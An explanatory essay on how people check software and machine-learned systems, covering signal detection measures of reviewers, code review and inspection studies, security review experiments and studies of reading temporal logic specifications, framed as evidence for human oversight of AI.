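# How people check software and machine-learned systems, and what this means for overseeing AI

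## What it means to check a system, and how checking is measured

To check a system is to examine it, or something it has produced, for faults, meaning flaws that the checker ought to find. A fault may be in a program, in the description of what the program should do, in a trained model, in one of the model's predictions or in an action that an AI system is about to take. Programmers read one another's code before they accept it, and radiologists look over scans that software has already labelled. More recently, office workers have begun to approve or refuse commands proposed by AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. All of these people sometimes misjudge whether what they are checking is sound.

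Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They divide it into monitoring the system and intervening when something is wrong, and they count it as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Putting someone in the role is not enough, and they warn that a badly designed role can leave a person responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it.

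### Verification and validation

Verifying a product means showing that it meets its specification, the statement of what it must do. Validating it means showing that it does what people need in the place where they will use it. NASA ties verification to the individual "shall" statements in a list of requirements. For a requirement that the pilot shall be able to reach every control, engineers can seat a pilot in a cockpit mock-up and watch. For other requirements, they calculate, inspect the finished part or run an instrumented test. Validation requires realistic conditions and typical users. When a result differs from what is required, NASA tells its engineers to stop and work out whether the product or the verification procedure is at fault.

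A product can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification for a hospital pump limits it to 10 units of a drug in any hour, and a programmer proves that the software never exceeds that limit. If the pump is used to treat children, and 10 units would harm a child, the pump is dangerous even though the proof is correct. Comparing the code with the specification won't reveal the fault, because the fault is in the specification.

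### What there is to check in a learned system

A person (or, increasingly, an AI system) writes an ordinary program as a series of instructions, and a reviewer can read each line and work out what it is for. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on numbers called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes how researchers choose the network's structure and a set of training data, and an algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on those data. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company's staff design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result, and that no human can easily decipher the network's connections. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large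 language model* (2025) says that the company's developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

There is now an exception at small scale. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) discusses a report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reads and writes weights directly. The model repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights, and it wrote game-playing networks from scratch. The paper also warns that tests of this ability can be misleading, because a network's number of inputs and outputs can be enough to identify the well-known dataset it was trained on, without reading any weights.

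A learned system usually lacks a complete specification too. Nobody has written down exactly what makes a summary faithful or a job applicant suitable, so a person checking an output often has to decide what was wanted while judging whether the system delivered it.

That leaves people with less direct ways to check. They can judge the outputs, which shows how the system behaves on the inputs they tried. They can also ask for an explanation, meaning any material meant to convey why a model gave a particular output. A common type is the feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed. For a refused loan, it might give a large negative score to two missed payments and a small positive one to income. Other explanations show similar past cases, or the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. An explanation can be wrong about the model. Even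 when it is right about the model, the input may be false, so an attribution can correctly identify missed payments as a reason for the refusal when the applicant never missed a payment.

Investigators can also look inside a network, at its weights or at its activations, the intermediate values it computes for a given input. Methods based on activations also depend on the choice of inputs. *Weight Oracles* (2026) notes that they cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless the investigator knows which inputs to probe.

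### Counting hits and false alarms

The same few numbers describe how well a check works, whatever the person looks at. The hit rate is the share of real faults the checker reports. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items the checker reports as faulty. The base rate is how common faults are among the items that reach the checker.

In everyday work nobody knows the hit rate, because nobody knows how many faults slipped through. Researchers therefore plant known faults and count how many a checker catches. They also need to include sound items, because a checker that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in a test of five AI models as reviewers. Each model saw recommendations, say for a restaurant on a budget, that were either right or broke exactly one of the customer's criteria. The five models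 caught between 99.3% and 100% of the planted errors, but one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. That figure rose to 96% when the recommendations came with a detailed account of the steps supposedly behind them.

Suppose a person reviews 1,000 outputs of an AI system, 5 of them faulty, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer catches 3 of the faulty outputs and misses 2, and also flags 5% of the 995 sound outputs, which is about 50. Of the roughly 53 flagged outputs, only 3 are faulty, or about 1 in 18.

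Most people find this surprising, but sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false flags. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, the same reviewer, with the same skill, would raise 120 real flags and 40 false ones, so three in four would be correct. For half the flags to be real in the original batch, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%.

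Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. This reviewer judges about 948 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, or 95%. A colleague who approved every output without reading it would score 99.5% while catching no errors.

So the assurance that "a person reviews everything" says very little. It is true of the careful reviewer and equally true of the colleague who clicks "approve" a thousand times. Even the careful reviewer only brings the share of faulty outputs among those accepted from 0.5% down to about 0.2%, and somebody then has to deal with the flags. At twenty minutes each, 53 flags take nearly eighteen hours, for three faults. Whether that is worth it depends on what the faults would have cost, but the question cannot even come up until both rates are known. (Both may also drift during the work, because rare faults are hard to stay alert for.)

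### Sensitivity and criterion

A person's hit rate and false alarm rate both depend on how well they can tell faulty items from sound ones and how readily they say "faulty". Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates these two factors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

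The theory treats each item as leaving the checker with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Faulty items leave a stronger impression on average, but there is noise in both directions, so some sound items look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. The checker sets a threshold, the criterion, and flags whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression that faulty items make and the average that sound items make, in units of their spread (standard deviations). The formulas are

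d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell faulty from sound at all. A positive c means a reluctance to flag, a negative c an eagerness to. The reviewer with rates of 60% and 5% has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, and a c of about 0.7, so this is someone with fair powers of discrimination who leans towards letting things pass.

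Three imaginary reviewers with the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 2, can behave very differently on those 1,000 outputs with 5 faults:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | c | Faults caught, on average | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 50% | 2% | about 1 | 2.5 | 20 | 1 in 9 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 0 | 4.2 | 159 | 1 in 39 |
| Eager to flag | 98% | 50% | about −1 | 4.9 | 498 | 1 in 103 |

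Shifting the criterion to get more hits always produces more false alarms too. Only a gain in sensitivity (d′) can improve one rate without worsening the other, so it matters whether a training course or a new tool has raised d′ or has only made people more suspicious.

The hit rate alone cannot show why detection has fallen. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain how to tell by also looking at the false-alarm rate. False alarms go up if sensitivity has dropped and go down if the person has become more reluctant to report. If there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, any drop would be too small to see, so the two causes become hard to tell apart.

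People can be equally accurate and still judge differently. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The study detected no significant difference in accuracy or sensitivity between people who received the system's recommendations and those who worked alone. But people who received recommendations had a lower criterion, by between 0.19 and 0.34 depending on the version of the help, which means they needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. Knowing more about the task raised sensitivity but did not change the criterion. The participants were online volunteers solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to a hospital or a code review. The criterion is still worth measuring,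 because it can shift without a detectable change in accuracy.

Where should the criterion sit? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard answer for people who check AI-assisted work. The checker should flag an item when the evidence favours "faulty" over "sound" by more than a certain ratio:

(share of sound items ÷ share of faulty items) × (stakes on a sound item ÷ stakes on a faulty item)

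The stakes on a sound item are the value of passing it plus the harm of a false alarm. The stakes on a faulty item are the value of catching it plus the harm of a miss. With 5 faults in 1,000 items, the first part of the product, the ratio of sound items to faulty ones, is 199. If the stakes were equal, the best policy for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would be to flag an item only when the evidence favoured a fault by at least 199 to 1, and that reviewer would catch about 5% of the faults. For the neutral reviewer's policy, which catches 84%, to be the best one, the stakes on a faulty item would have to be 199 times those on a sound one. An organisation that wants rare faults caught therefore has to treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm, and keep doing so when the false alarms arrive.

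The simple formula for d′ assumes that impressions of faulty and sound items follow normal curves of equal width, which real data may not do. Small tests are a more common problem. With five planted faults, one more catch raises the hit rate by twenty percentage points, and a perfect score makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of faults, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. This makes the calculation possible, but five faults are still very little evidence.

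### Calibration

Many AI systems attach a confidence to their outputs, and checkers use it to decide what to check. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the outputs are right. For example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. If a system is right on only 150 of 200 such answers, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. People's confidence in their own verdicts can also be well or badly calibrated.

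Good calibration alone does not help a checker find errors. A system that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The Brier score, which Benk and Miller used to compare accuracy, also reflects how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The system that always states 70% scores 0.21, while one that stated 100% for each right answer and 0% for each wrong one would score 0.

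### Where the evidence comes from

Measurements of checking come from several fields. Software engineers study how people inspect programs and specifications. Human-factors psychologists study operators who monitor automatic equipment in places such as cockpits and nuclear plants. Usable-security researchers study how people respond to warnings and permission requests, and human-computer interaction researchers study how people make decisions with a model's advice. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar that brought several of these fields together, includes a talk in which Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many of the supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are old ones. Gaube and colleagues agree up to a point, but they think that the scale and opacity of current systems, and agents that act on their own over many steps, also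 create difficulties that earlier automation did not. The older findings can be applied most safely where the task has changed least, as when a person reads code.

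## Reading code to find defects

In a code review, somebody other than the author reads a program, or a change to one, before it becomes part of the product. For more than forty years, researchers have measured how many faults these readers catch. In one of the best-known experiments, professional programmers spent nearly three hours on each program, which was a few hundred lines long, and found about half of the faults.

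### From formal inspections to small changes

Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal version of the practice, the inspection, in 1976. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) sets out the three steps that many organisations came to follow. Several reviewers read the code separately, then they meet and agree on a list of faults, and finally the author repairs them. At Lucent Technologies, the telephone equipment company that Porter and colleagues studied, one reviewer paraphrased the code aloud at the meeting, a few lines at a time, while the others raised problems. A moderator ran the meeting and made sure that the author repaired the faults. Fagan's reviewers prepared for the meeting mainly by getting to know the code, whereas Lucent's looked for faults before they met.

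The median inspection at Lucent took about 22 person-hours per thousand lines of code, and 21 working days passed between the request for an inspection and the last repair. One release of the company's telephone switch could need around 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people.

Most reviews today are lighter. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, describe how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, handled them in 2013. A developer uploaded a change and asked a designated reviewer for that part of the software to check it. The reviewer approved or rejected it, often with written comments, and nobody held a meeting. Mozilla told reviewers to approve a change if they believed it did no harm and came with suitable tests. Changes to the core of the software also needed a "super review" from one of about 30 senior developers. The median change was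 34 lines long, while a typical unit of code at Lucent was about 300 lines.

### Reading by stepwise abstraction

Neither organisation prescribed a way of reading. One systematic method is stepwise abstraction. The reader starts with the smallest self-contained pieces of the program and describes what each one does with any input it might receive. The reader then combines these descriptions into descriptions of larger pieces, until one covers the whole program, and compares that one with the specification.

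A small program from the experiment in Basili and Selby (1985), *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, shows how reading code can expose a fault. The program keeps a list of up to five numbers and a counter. According to the specification, the routine FIRST returns the first number in the list, or zero if the list is empty. The counter starts at 0 when a list is created, and adding a number raises it to 1. But FIRST returns zero whenever the counter is 1 or less, so for a list that holds one number, it returns zero instead of that number.

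Each routine looks correct when read alone. The reader finds the fault only by comparing the two descriptions, which differ on what an empty list looks like. Basili and Selby call this an interface fault, meaning that one part of a program relies on a wrong assumption about something outside it.

### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby compared this way of reading with two kinds of testing. Their 74 participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The study used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 faults in total. Some faults were the original programmers' mistakes and others were planted. Each participant checked three of the programs, using a different technique on each.

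Code readers received the specification and the source code but could not run the program. Functional testers worked from the specification without seeing the code. They chose inputs, including values at the edges of the permitted range, and compared the program's output with what the specification required. Structural testers read the code and chose inputs that would execute every statement in it. They received the specification only after running these tests, to judge the output.

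The professionals did best by reading, even though most of their experience was with functional testing:

| Technique (32 professionals) | Faults found per program | Share of faults found | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | about 60% | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | about 50% | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | about 39% | 1.82 |

(The shares are calculated from the overall average of 49.8% and the differences between techniques that Basili and Selby report.) The share for reading was 16 percentage points higher than the average for the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval 10 to 22). The hourly figures also understate the benefit of reading, because someone who finds a fault by reading already knows where it is in the code, while a tester who sees a wrong output still has to find the cause.

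A tester has to choose an input that makes the program misbehave and then notice the misbehavior. Basili and Selby measured these two steps separately by secretly recording the test inputs of 61 participants. On average, the inputs exposed 68% of a program's faults, and the testers noticed only 70.3% of the faults visible in the output, even though they had the specification at hand. Multiplying the two rates implies that they found about 48% of all the faults. Anybody who checks a system by looking at its outputs can also miss faults that are visible there.

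The testers' inputs executed 97% of the statements in the programs on average, but people who executed more statements did not find more faults. One reason is that a test cannot execute code that the programmer forgot to write. When a program contained faults caused by missing code, 44% of the people using structural testing found none of them.

The techniques also caught different kinds of faults. Across all participants, readers found almost half of the interface faults, compared with 31% for functional testers and about a quarter for structural testers. Functional testers found about two thirds of the control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch for some input, while readers found about 43%. Hardly anyone reported a misspelled error message ("word to long"), though some may have seen it and thought it too trivial to mention.

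Reading did not always do better than testing. In one group of students, readers and functional testers did equally well and both beat the structural testers. In the other group, the three techniques showed no significant difference. Earlier experiments disagreed too. One found reading inferior to functional testing and another found no difference, though their participants did not read by stepwise abstraction. The programs were also short, and they had no comments, which probably made reading harder. It would not be safe to conclude that reading always beats testing, but the experiment shows that reading can find faults that a competent tester misses, and that testing can find faults that a competent reader misses.

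After each session, the professionals also estimated what share of the program's faults they had found. Their estimates averaged 75%, but they had found an average of 50%. Code readers judged their own work most accurately, with a strong correlation between their estimates and their results (0.79, where 1 is a perfect match). Functional testers' estimates had no relationship to their results, yet the professionals believed that functional testing was the most effective technique. A reviewer's feeling of having been thorough is therefore poor evidence that few faults remain.

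### Vulnerabilities that reviewers miss

Security faults, or vulnerabilities, are harder to find because the program may work perfectly for every honest user. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Most of them (105) had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not mention security at first.

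Each participant received one of two versions. In one, the program pasted an employee's identification code into a database command exactly as the user had typed it, so an attacker could type text that the database would treat as part of the command. This fault, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and even in jokes. In the other, the program did not check the number of holiday days an employee wanted to buy, so anyone who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying it. Both faults come from trusting what a user types, and both are easy to fix.

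After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again:

| Fault | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 13 of the remaining 28 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 | 7 of the remaining 52 | 45 |

Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection at first as the unchecked quantity (65% against 21%). Braz and colleagues' figure of "seven times more likely" is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Participants who found the injection often said they recognised it as a common problem. The unchecked quantity follows no familiar pattern, so a reviewer has to imagine what a dishonest user might do.

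Twenty participants found the vulnerability only after the warning, and many of them explained that they had been checking whether the code worked, not thinking about security. That fits with Braz and Bacchelli (2022), who interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 practitioners. Most did not immediately mention security when they described what they look for in a review. But 60 of the 146 participants still missed the vulnerability after the warning. Some lacked the necessary knowledge, and eight of those whose code contained the unchecked quantity mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

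The effect of the warning is hard to generalize to daily work. Participants learned from it what to look for and that there was something to find, which reviewers don't normally know. Nobody reread the code without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from reading it twice, although the fact that no participant found the ordinary bug on the second reading counts against that explanation. Everyone's code contained a vulnerability, so the experiment could not measure how many false alarms such a warning would cause.

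Vulnerable changes are also rare. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, or about 1 in 650. The true proportion may be higher, since the search probably missed some vulnerabilities. Even so, a reviewer who expects a vulnerability in every review will nearly always be wrong.

Reviewers can miss vulnerabilities even when they know some are present. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which would be expected if some needed less evidence than others before reporting a vulnerability.

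### Bugs that pass review

Experiments with planted faults measure what share of the faults reviewers find, but under artificial conditions. Kononenko and colleagues instead looked at what happened to changes that Mozilla's reviewers approved in 2013. Of the 28,127 reviews, 15,188 (54%) approved a change that later appeared to have introduced a bug.

To trace bugs to their origins, the researchers took each change that fixed a bug and listed the lines it removed or replaced. They looked up which earlier change had last touched those lines. They counted that earlier change as the source of the bug if it was already in the software when somebody reported the bug.

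This method can count sound changes as faulty and miss faulty ones. Mozilla's records do not separate bug reports from requests for new features, so Kononenko and colleagues had to treat every change as a bug fix. If a developer replaced a sound line to add a feature, the change that introduced that line could look faulty. In a manual check, 9% of the suspect changes involved only formatting, comments or blank lines. The method also ignores fixes that only add lines, and it cannot count undiscovered bugs.

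The 54% is the share of changes in which reviewers missed at least one bug, not the share of bugs they missed. A change counts the same whether its reviewer caught nine of its ten bugs or approved it unread. The figure does show that approval was weak evidence that a change was free of bugs, even in a project that required a review of every change.

### What the share of comments about bugs can show

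Few code review comments are about bugs, which some people take as evidence that reviews do not find them. Of the issues that reviewers recorded at Lucent's meetings, 18% were faults that affected how the program worked, 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% needed no change. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source browser project, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

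But the share of comments that concern faults doesn't show what share of the code's faults reviewers catch, because it leaves out the faults nobody commented on. If 18 out of 100 comments each identify a different fault, the reviewers caught 90% of the faults if the code had 20, but only 10% if it had 180.

The proportion of real faults among the issues reviewers raise can also change when the number of faults found does not. If Lucent's reviewers had stopped commenting on style and readability, it would have risen from 18% to 45%. The figure does show where reviewers' effort goes. Porter and colleagues suggest that automated tools or agreed standards might handle much of the discussion about style, which would leave reviewers more time for faults.

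### Size and pace

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. This advice comes from a study of reviews at Cisco, published by SmartBear, which sells code-review software and so had an interest in the subject. That doesn't make the study wrong, but the measure behind the advice is also weak.

That measure is the number of faults found per line of code. Suppose reviewers find 2 faults in a change of 200 lines and 5 in a change of 1,000. The smaller change yields 10 faults per thousand lines and the larger one 5. The reviewers may have grown tired and missed half of the faults in the larger change, or it may have contained long stretches of simple, repetitive code with few faults to find. Porter and colleagues call the measure inaccurate because faults per line measures detection only if all code has the same density of faults. They used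 it because nobody knew how many faults the code contained, but they assigned teams to pieces of code at random, which spreads easy and difficult code across the teams. Ordinary reviews lack this random assignment.

Pace is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Reviewers who take longer may find more faults because they read more carefully, but finding more faults also takes more time. In a second analysis of the Lucent data, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) found only a weak correlation (0.26) between preparation time and faults found. They left preparation time out of their statistical model because they could not tell cause from effect.

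Reading slowly does not guarantee that people will find the defects. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, or fewer than 100 lines an hour, and still missed half of the faults. By comparison, Lucent generally kept to a maximum of 300 lines in two hours.

The general advice to keep changes small has better support. At Mozilla, larger changes and changes spread over more files were more likely to pass review with a bug in them. This is partly unavoidable, since a longer change has more places for a bug to be. Still, a small change is easier to hold in mind, and a reviewer who faces 2,000 lines can reasonably ask the author to divide them, though the evidence doesn't show that reviewing stops working at 400 lines. Mozilla reviewers with more requests waiting were also more likely to approve a change that later proved faulty.

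These Mozilla results are all weak associations. Kononenko and colleagues' statistical models explained between 12% and 17% of the variation in whether a reviewed change turned out to be buggy.

### File order, checklists and other people's comments

Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, which has nothing to do with where the faults are. A reviewer who follows the list gives the last files whatever time and attention remain. Starting with the file where a fault would do the most damage takes no extra time.

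Checklists have a good record in formal inspections, but that does not show whether they help in quick reviews of small changes. The holiday experiment suggests that their wording would matter. A general reminder that the code contained a vulnerability helped only 7 of the 52 people who had missed the unchecked quantity. A question such as "What happens if this number is negative?" would have directed them to the problem. But nobody can write down every such question in advance, and a long list takes time to work through. Braz and colleagues recommend teaching developers with concrete examples of attacks, because their participants recognised the attack they already knew far more often.

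An earlier reviewer's comment can also remind later reviewers of a kind of fault they had not considered. At Mozilla, approved changes were less likely to prove faulty when more people had joined the discussion. But in three of the four sets of changes that Kononenko and colleagues analysed, longer lists of people receiving notifications were associated with more missed bugs. They suggest that people are on those lists for too many different reasons for the number to mean much.

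### How many reviewers, and which ones

The Lucent experiment tested whether adding reviewers catches more faults in real work. Over 18 months, Porter and colleagues randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each of 88 inspections of a new compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Some pieces of code went through two inspections by different teams.

Two reviewers found more faults than one, and single reviewers did so poorly in one-session inspections that the researchers stopped using them. Four reviewers did not find significantly more faults than two, and splitting four reviewers into two teams of two made no significant difference. When the code's author had to repair the faults the first team found before the second team could begin, the median time to complete an inspection doubled from about 10 working days to 20, and the teams did not reliably find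 more faults.

Teams of four did no better than teams of two, which is surprising because reviewers at Lucent rarely found the same faults. Individual members of larger teams also found as many faults during preparation as members of smaller ones. Porter and colleagues found that larger teams dismissed more of the reported issues at their meetings, and they suspect that some of those issues were real faults. Teams first found about 30% of the faults at these meetings, but larger teams did not gain more from meeting than smaller ones. With only 13 four-person inspections, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

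When two people check the same code independently, the number of faults they both find can be used to make a rough estimate of the total. If one finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimate is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain. Reviewers at Lucent often had no faults in common, which made the calculation impossible, and the researchers gave up on it. Two long lists with no faults in common still give a manager reason to suspect that many faults remain, unless the reviewers were deliberately looking for different things.

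Who reviews the code seems to matter more than how many people review it. In their second analysis, Porter and colleagues found that the reviewers, the code's authors and the code itself accounted for far more of the variation in faults found than the size and arrangement of the teams. Which part of the compiler the code belonged to, how long it was, and whether either of two particular reviewers took part explained about half of the variation. The pool had only 11 regular reviewers, so the exact proportion may not hold elsewhere. Some of these reviewers raised few issues, some raised many that the meeting then dismissed, and others concentrated on style.

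Seniority only roughly predicts who will be good at finding defects. In Basili and Selby's study, the most experienced professionals found 5.0 faults per program and the least experienced found 3.9, but years of experience correlated only weakly with the number of faults found (0.22). At Mozilla, reviewers who had completed more reviews were less likely to let a bug through. In the holiday experiment, years of professional experience did not predict who would find the vulnerability. The people who found it tended to review code often and to think about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

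## Checking a specification instead of the program

If competent readers miss half of the faults in a few hundred lines of code, it makes sense to have a machine do the checking. An engineer writes down what the program must do in a formal language, where every expression has an exact mathematical meaning. Software then tries to prove that the program meets this specification for every possible input. If the proof succeeds, a person only has to check the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program.

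Researchers have made a similar proposal for robots. A robot's policy, the rule that decides what it does in each situation, may be a neural network that nobody can read. Some learning methods produce logical formulas instead. Their developers call these formulas interpretable, meaning that a person can read one and judge whether the robot will do what its users need.

In both cases the machine takes over verification and the person still does the validation. Validation may well be the more important of the two. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who argues that unsafe requirements, not coding errors, cause virtually all accidents involving software.

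### Rules about time

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change. In linear temporal logic, time is a sequence of moments, and three of the main operators are:

- **always** x: x holds now and at every later moment
- **eventually** x: x holds now or at some later moment
- x **until** y: y holds at some point, and x holds at every moment before that

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits, so a rule can refer to the first 10 steps or to a speed below some value.

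Suppose a robot has to take a flag and carry it home within 30 steps, without ever touching an opponent. An engineer proposes this rule:

*eventually, within 10 steps, the robot is at the flag; and always, during the first 10 steps, the robot is not touching the opponent*

A robot can obey this safe-looking rule and still lose, by taking the flag at step 8, then turning round and running into the opponent at step 12. A machine could correctly prove that this robot follows the rule.

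The engineer has to put one "eventually" inside the other: within 10 steps the robot is at the flag and, within 20 steps of that moment, it is at home. It isn't enough to extend the second part to 30 steps and add "eventually, within 30 steps, the robot is at home", because a robot that starts at home meets that condition at step 0 and can then walk to the flag and stay there.

A reader can reject a rule after finding one losing path, but to accept it, the reader has to be sure that no path it permits is a losing one.

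### People judging whether a rule is safe

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can make this judgement. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops formal languages and proofs for computer systems. Participants learned the notation and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 rules, drawn at random from a set of 60, for a simple game of capture the flag in which the opponents never moved.

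For each rule, participants saw a map and chose one of three answers. A rule was valid if at least one plan could obey it and every plan that did would win. Otherwise, it was invalid. Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%, and answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the 60 rules were valid.

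The participants' errors leaned in that direction. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A checker who does this will tend to approve rules that also allow a loss.

Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder either, but all the rules were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

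People were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for a supervisor to use in deciding which verdicts to check again.

Siu and colleagues also searched for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed people can interpret such rules. Three cited relevant work from the social sciences but did not use it in their methods. None of the 25 involved anyone other than the authors in interpreting the specifications.

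### Working through examples first

Perhaps people would do better if they had to work out what a rule allows before judging it. Hurley and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 people, who each judged ten rules. The robot now had to reach a target within 30 steps while staying more than one space away from its opponents, and participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

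A control group only judged the rules. The other two groups had to draw paths on the map before answering. They needed three winning paths that obeyed a rule to call it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
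| Drew paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra time did not significantly improve scores. Each group had only about 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The scores are higher than in the first study, but guessing between two possible answers gives 50%.

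A person can do the exercise as instructed and still approve a bad rule, because three winning paths do not rule out a losing one. This weakness may explain the result. People also misread the rules as they drew, and without feedback, 34% of their paths broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. When a rule was invalid, correct answers came with rule-obeying paths *less* often than incorrect answers did. Some participants apparently reached the right verdict by drawing a losing path that the rule already forbade.

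### Mistakes by trained readers

Most of these participants were new to temporal logic. *Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, studied people who already had experience with it. The research began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic in a talk, and an audience with some knowledge of the subject did not notice. Between 2020 and 2022, the team gave questions to university students who had taken classes in linear temporal logic and to 29 researchers who had used it before.

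| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sequence of events satisfies a formula | 12% wrong | 3% wrong | 14% wrong |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

The first row is calculated from the number of answers in which Greenman and colleagues identified a misconception. The 2022 group had only 11 students, but its error rates were close to those of the previous year's class of 57.

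Many people misread "until". A rule that an alarm sounds until an operator responds also means that an operator will eventually respond, and half of the 2021 students missed this at least once when translating formulas into English. When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". For example, a rule might say that a train's engine must be off if its door is open. Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment, and the engine may run with the door open after that.

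The slides for *Little Tricky Logic* include a mistake that is harder to see. The task is to write a formula for a red light that is on at exactly one moment. One wrong answer requires the light to be on eventually and, whenever it is on, to be always off. Since "always" includes the present moment, the light would have to be on and off at once, so no system can satisfy the formula. The correct version requires the light to be off from the *next* moment onwards.

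Older experiments used Z, a notation that describes what each operation does to the state of a system. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people with some knowledge of Z and training in logic. In one of their four experiments, 40 people drew conclusions from "if-then" rules. Their conclusions were right 90% of the time when the rules described realistic systems and 79% of the time when the rules described coloured shapes.

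In one question about a nuclear reactor, participants read that if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the status report is not "OK". They then had to say what follows about the temperature when the report is not "OK". Nothing follows, because the report might have another cause. On the hardest questions of this type, up to 45% of participants drew the invalid conclusion. Realistic wording does not always help, since in the other experiments the group with abstract material did better on many of the tasks.

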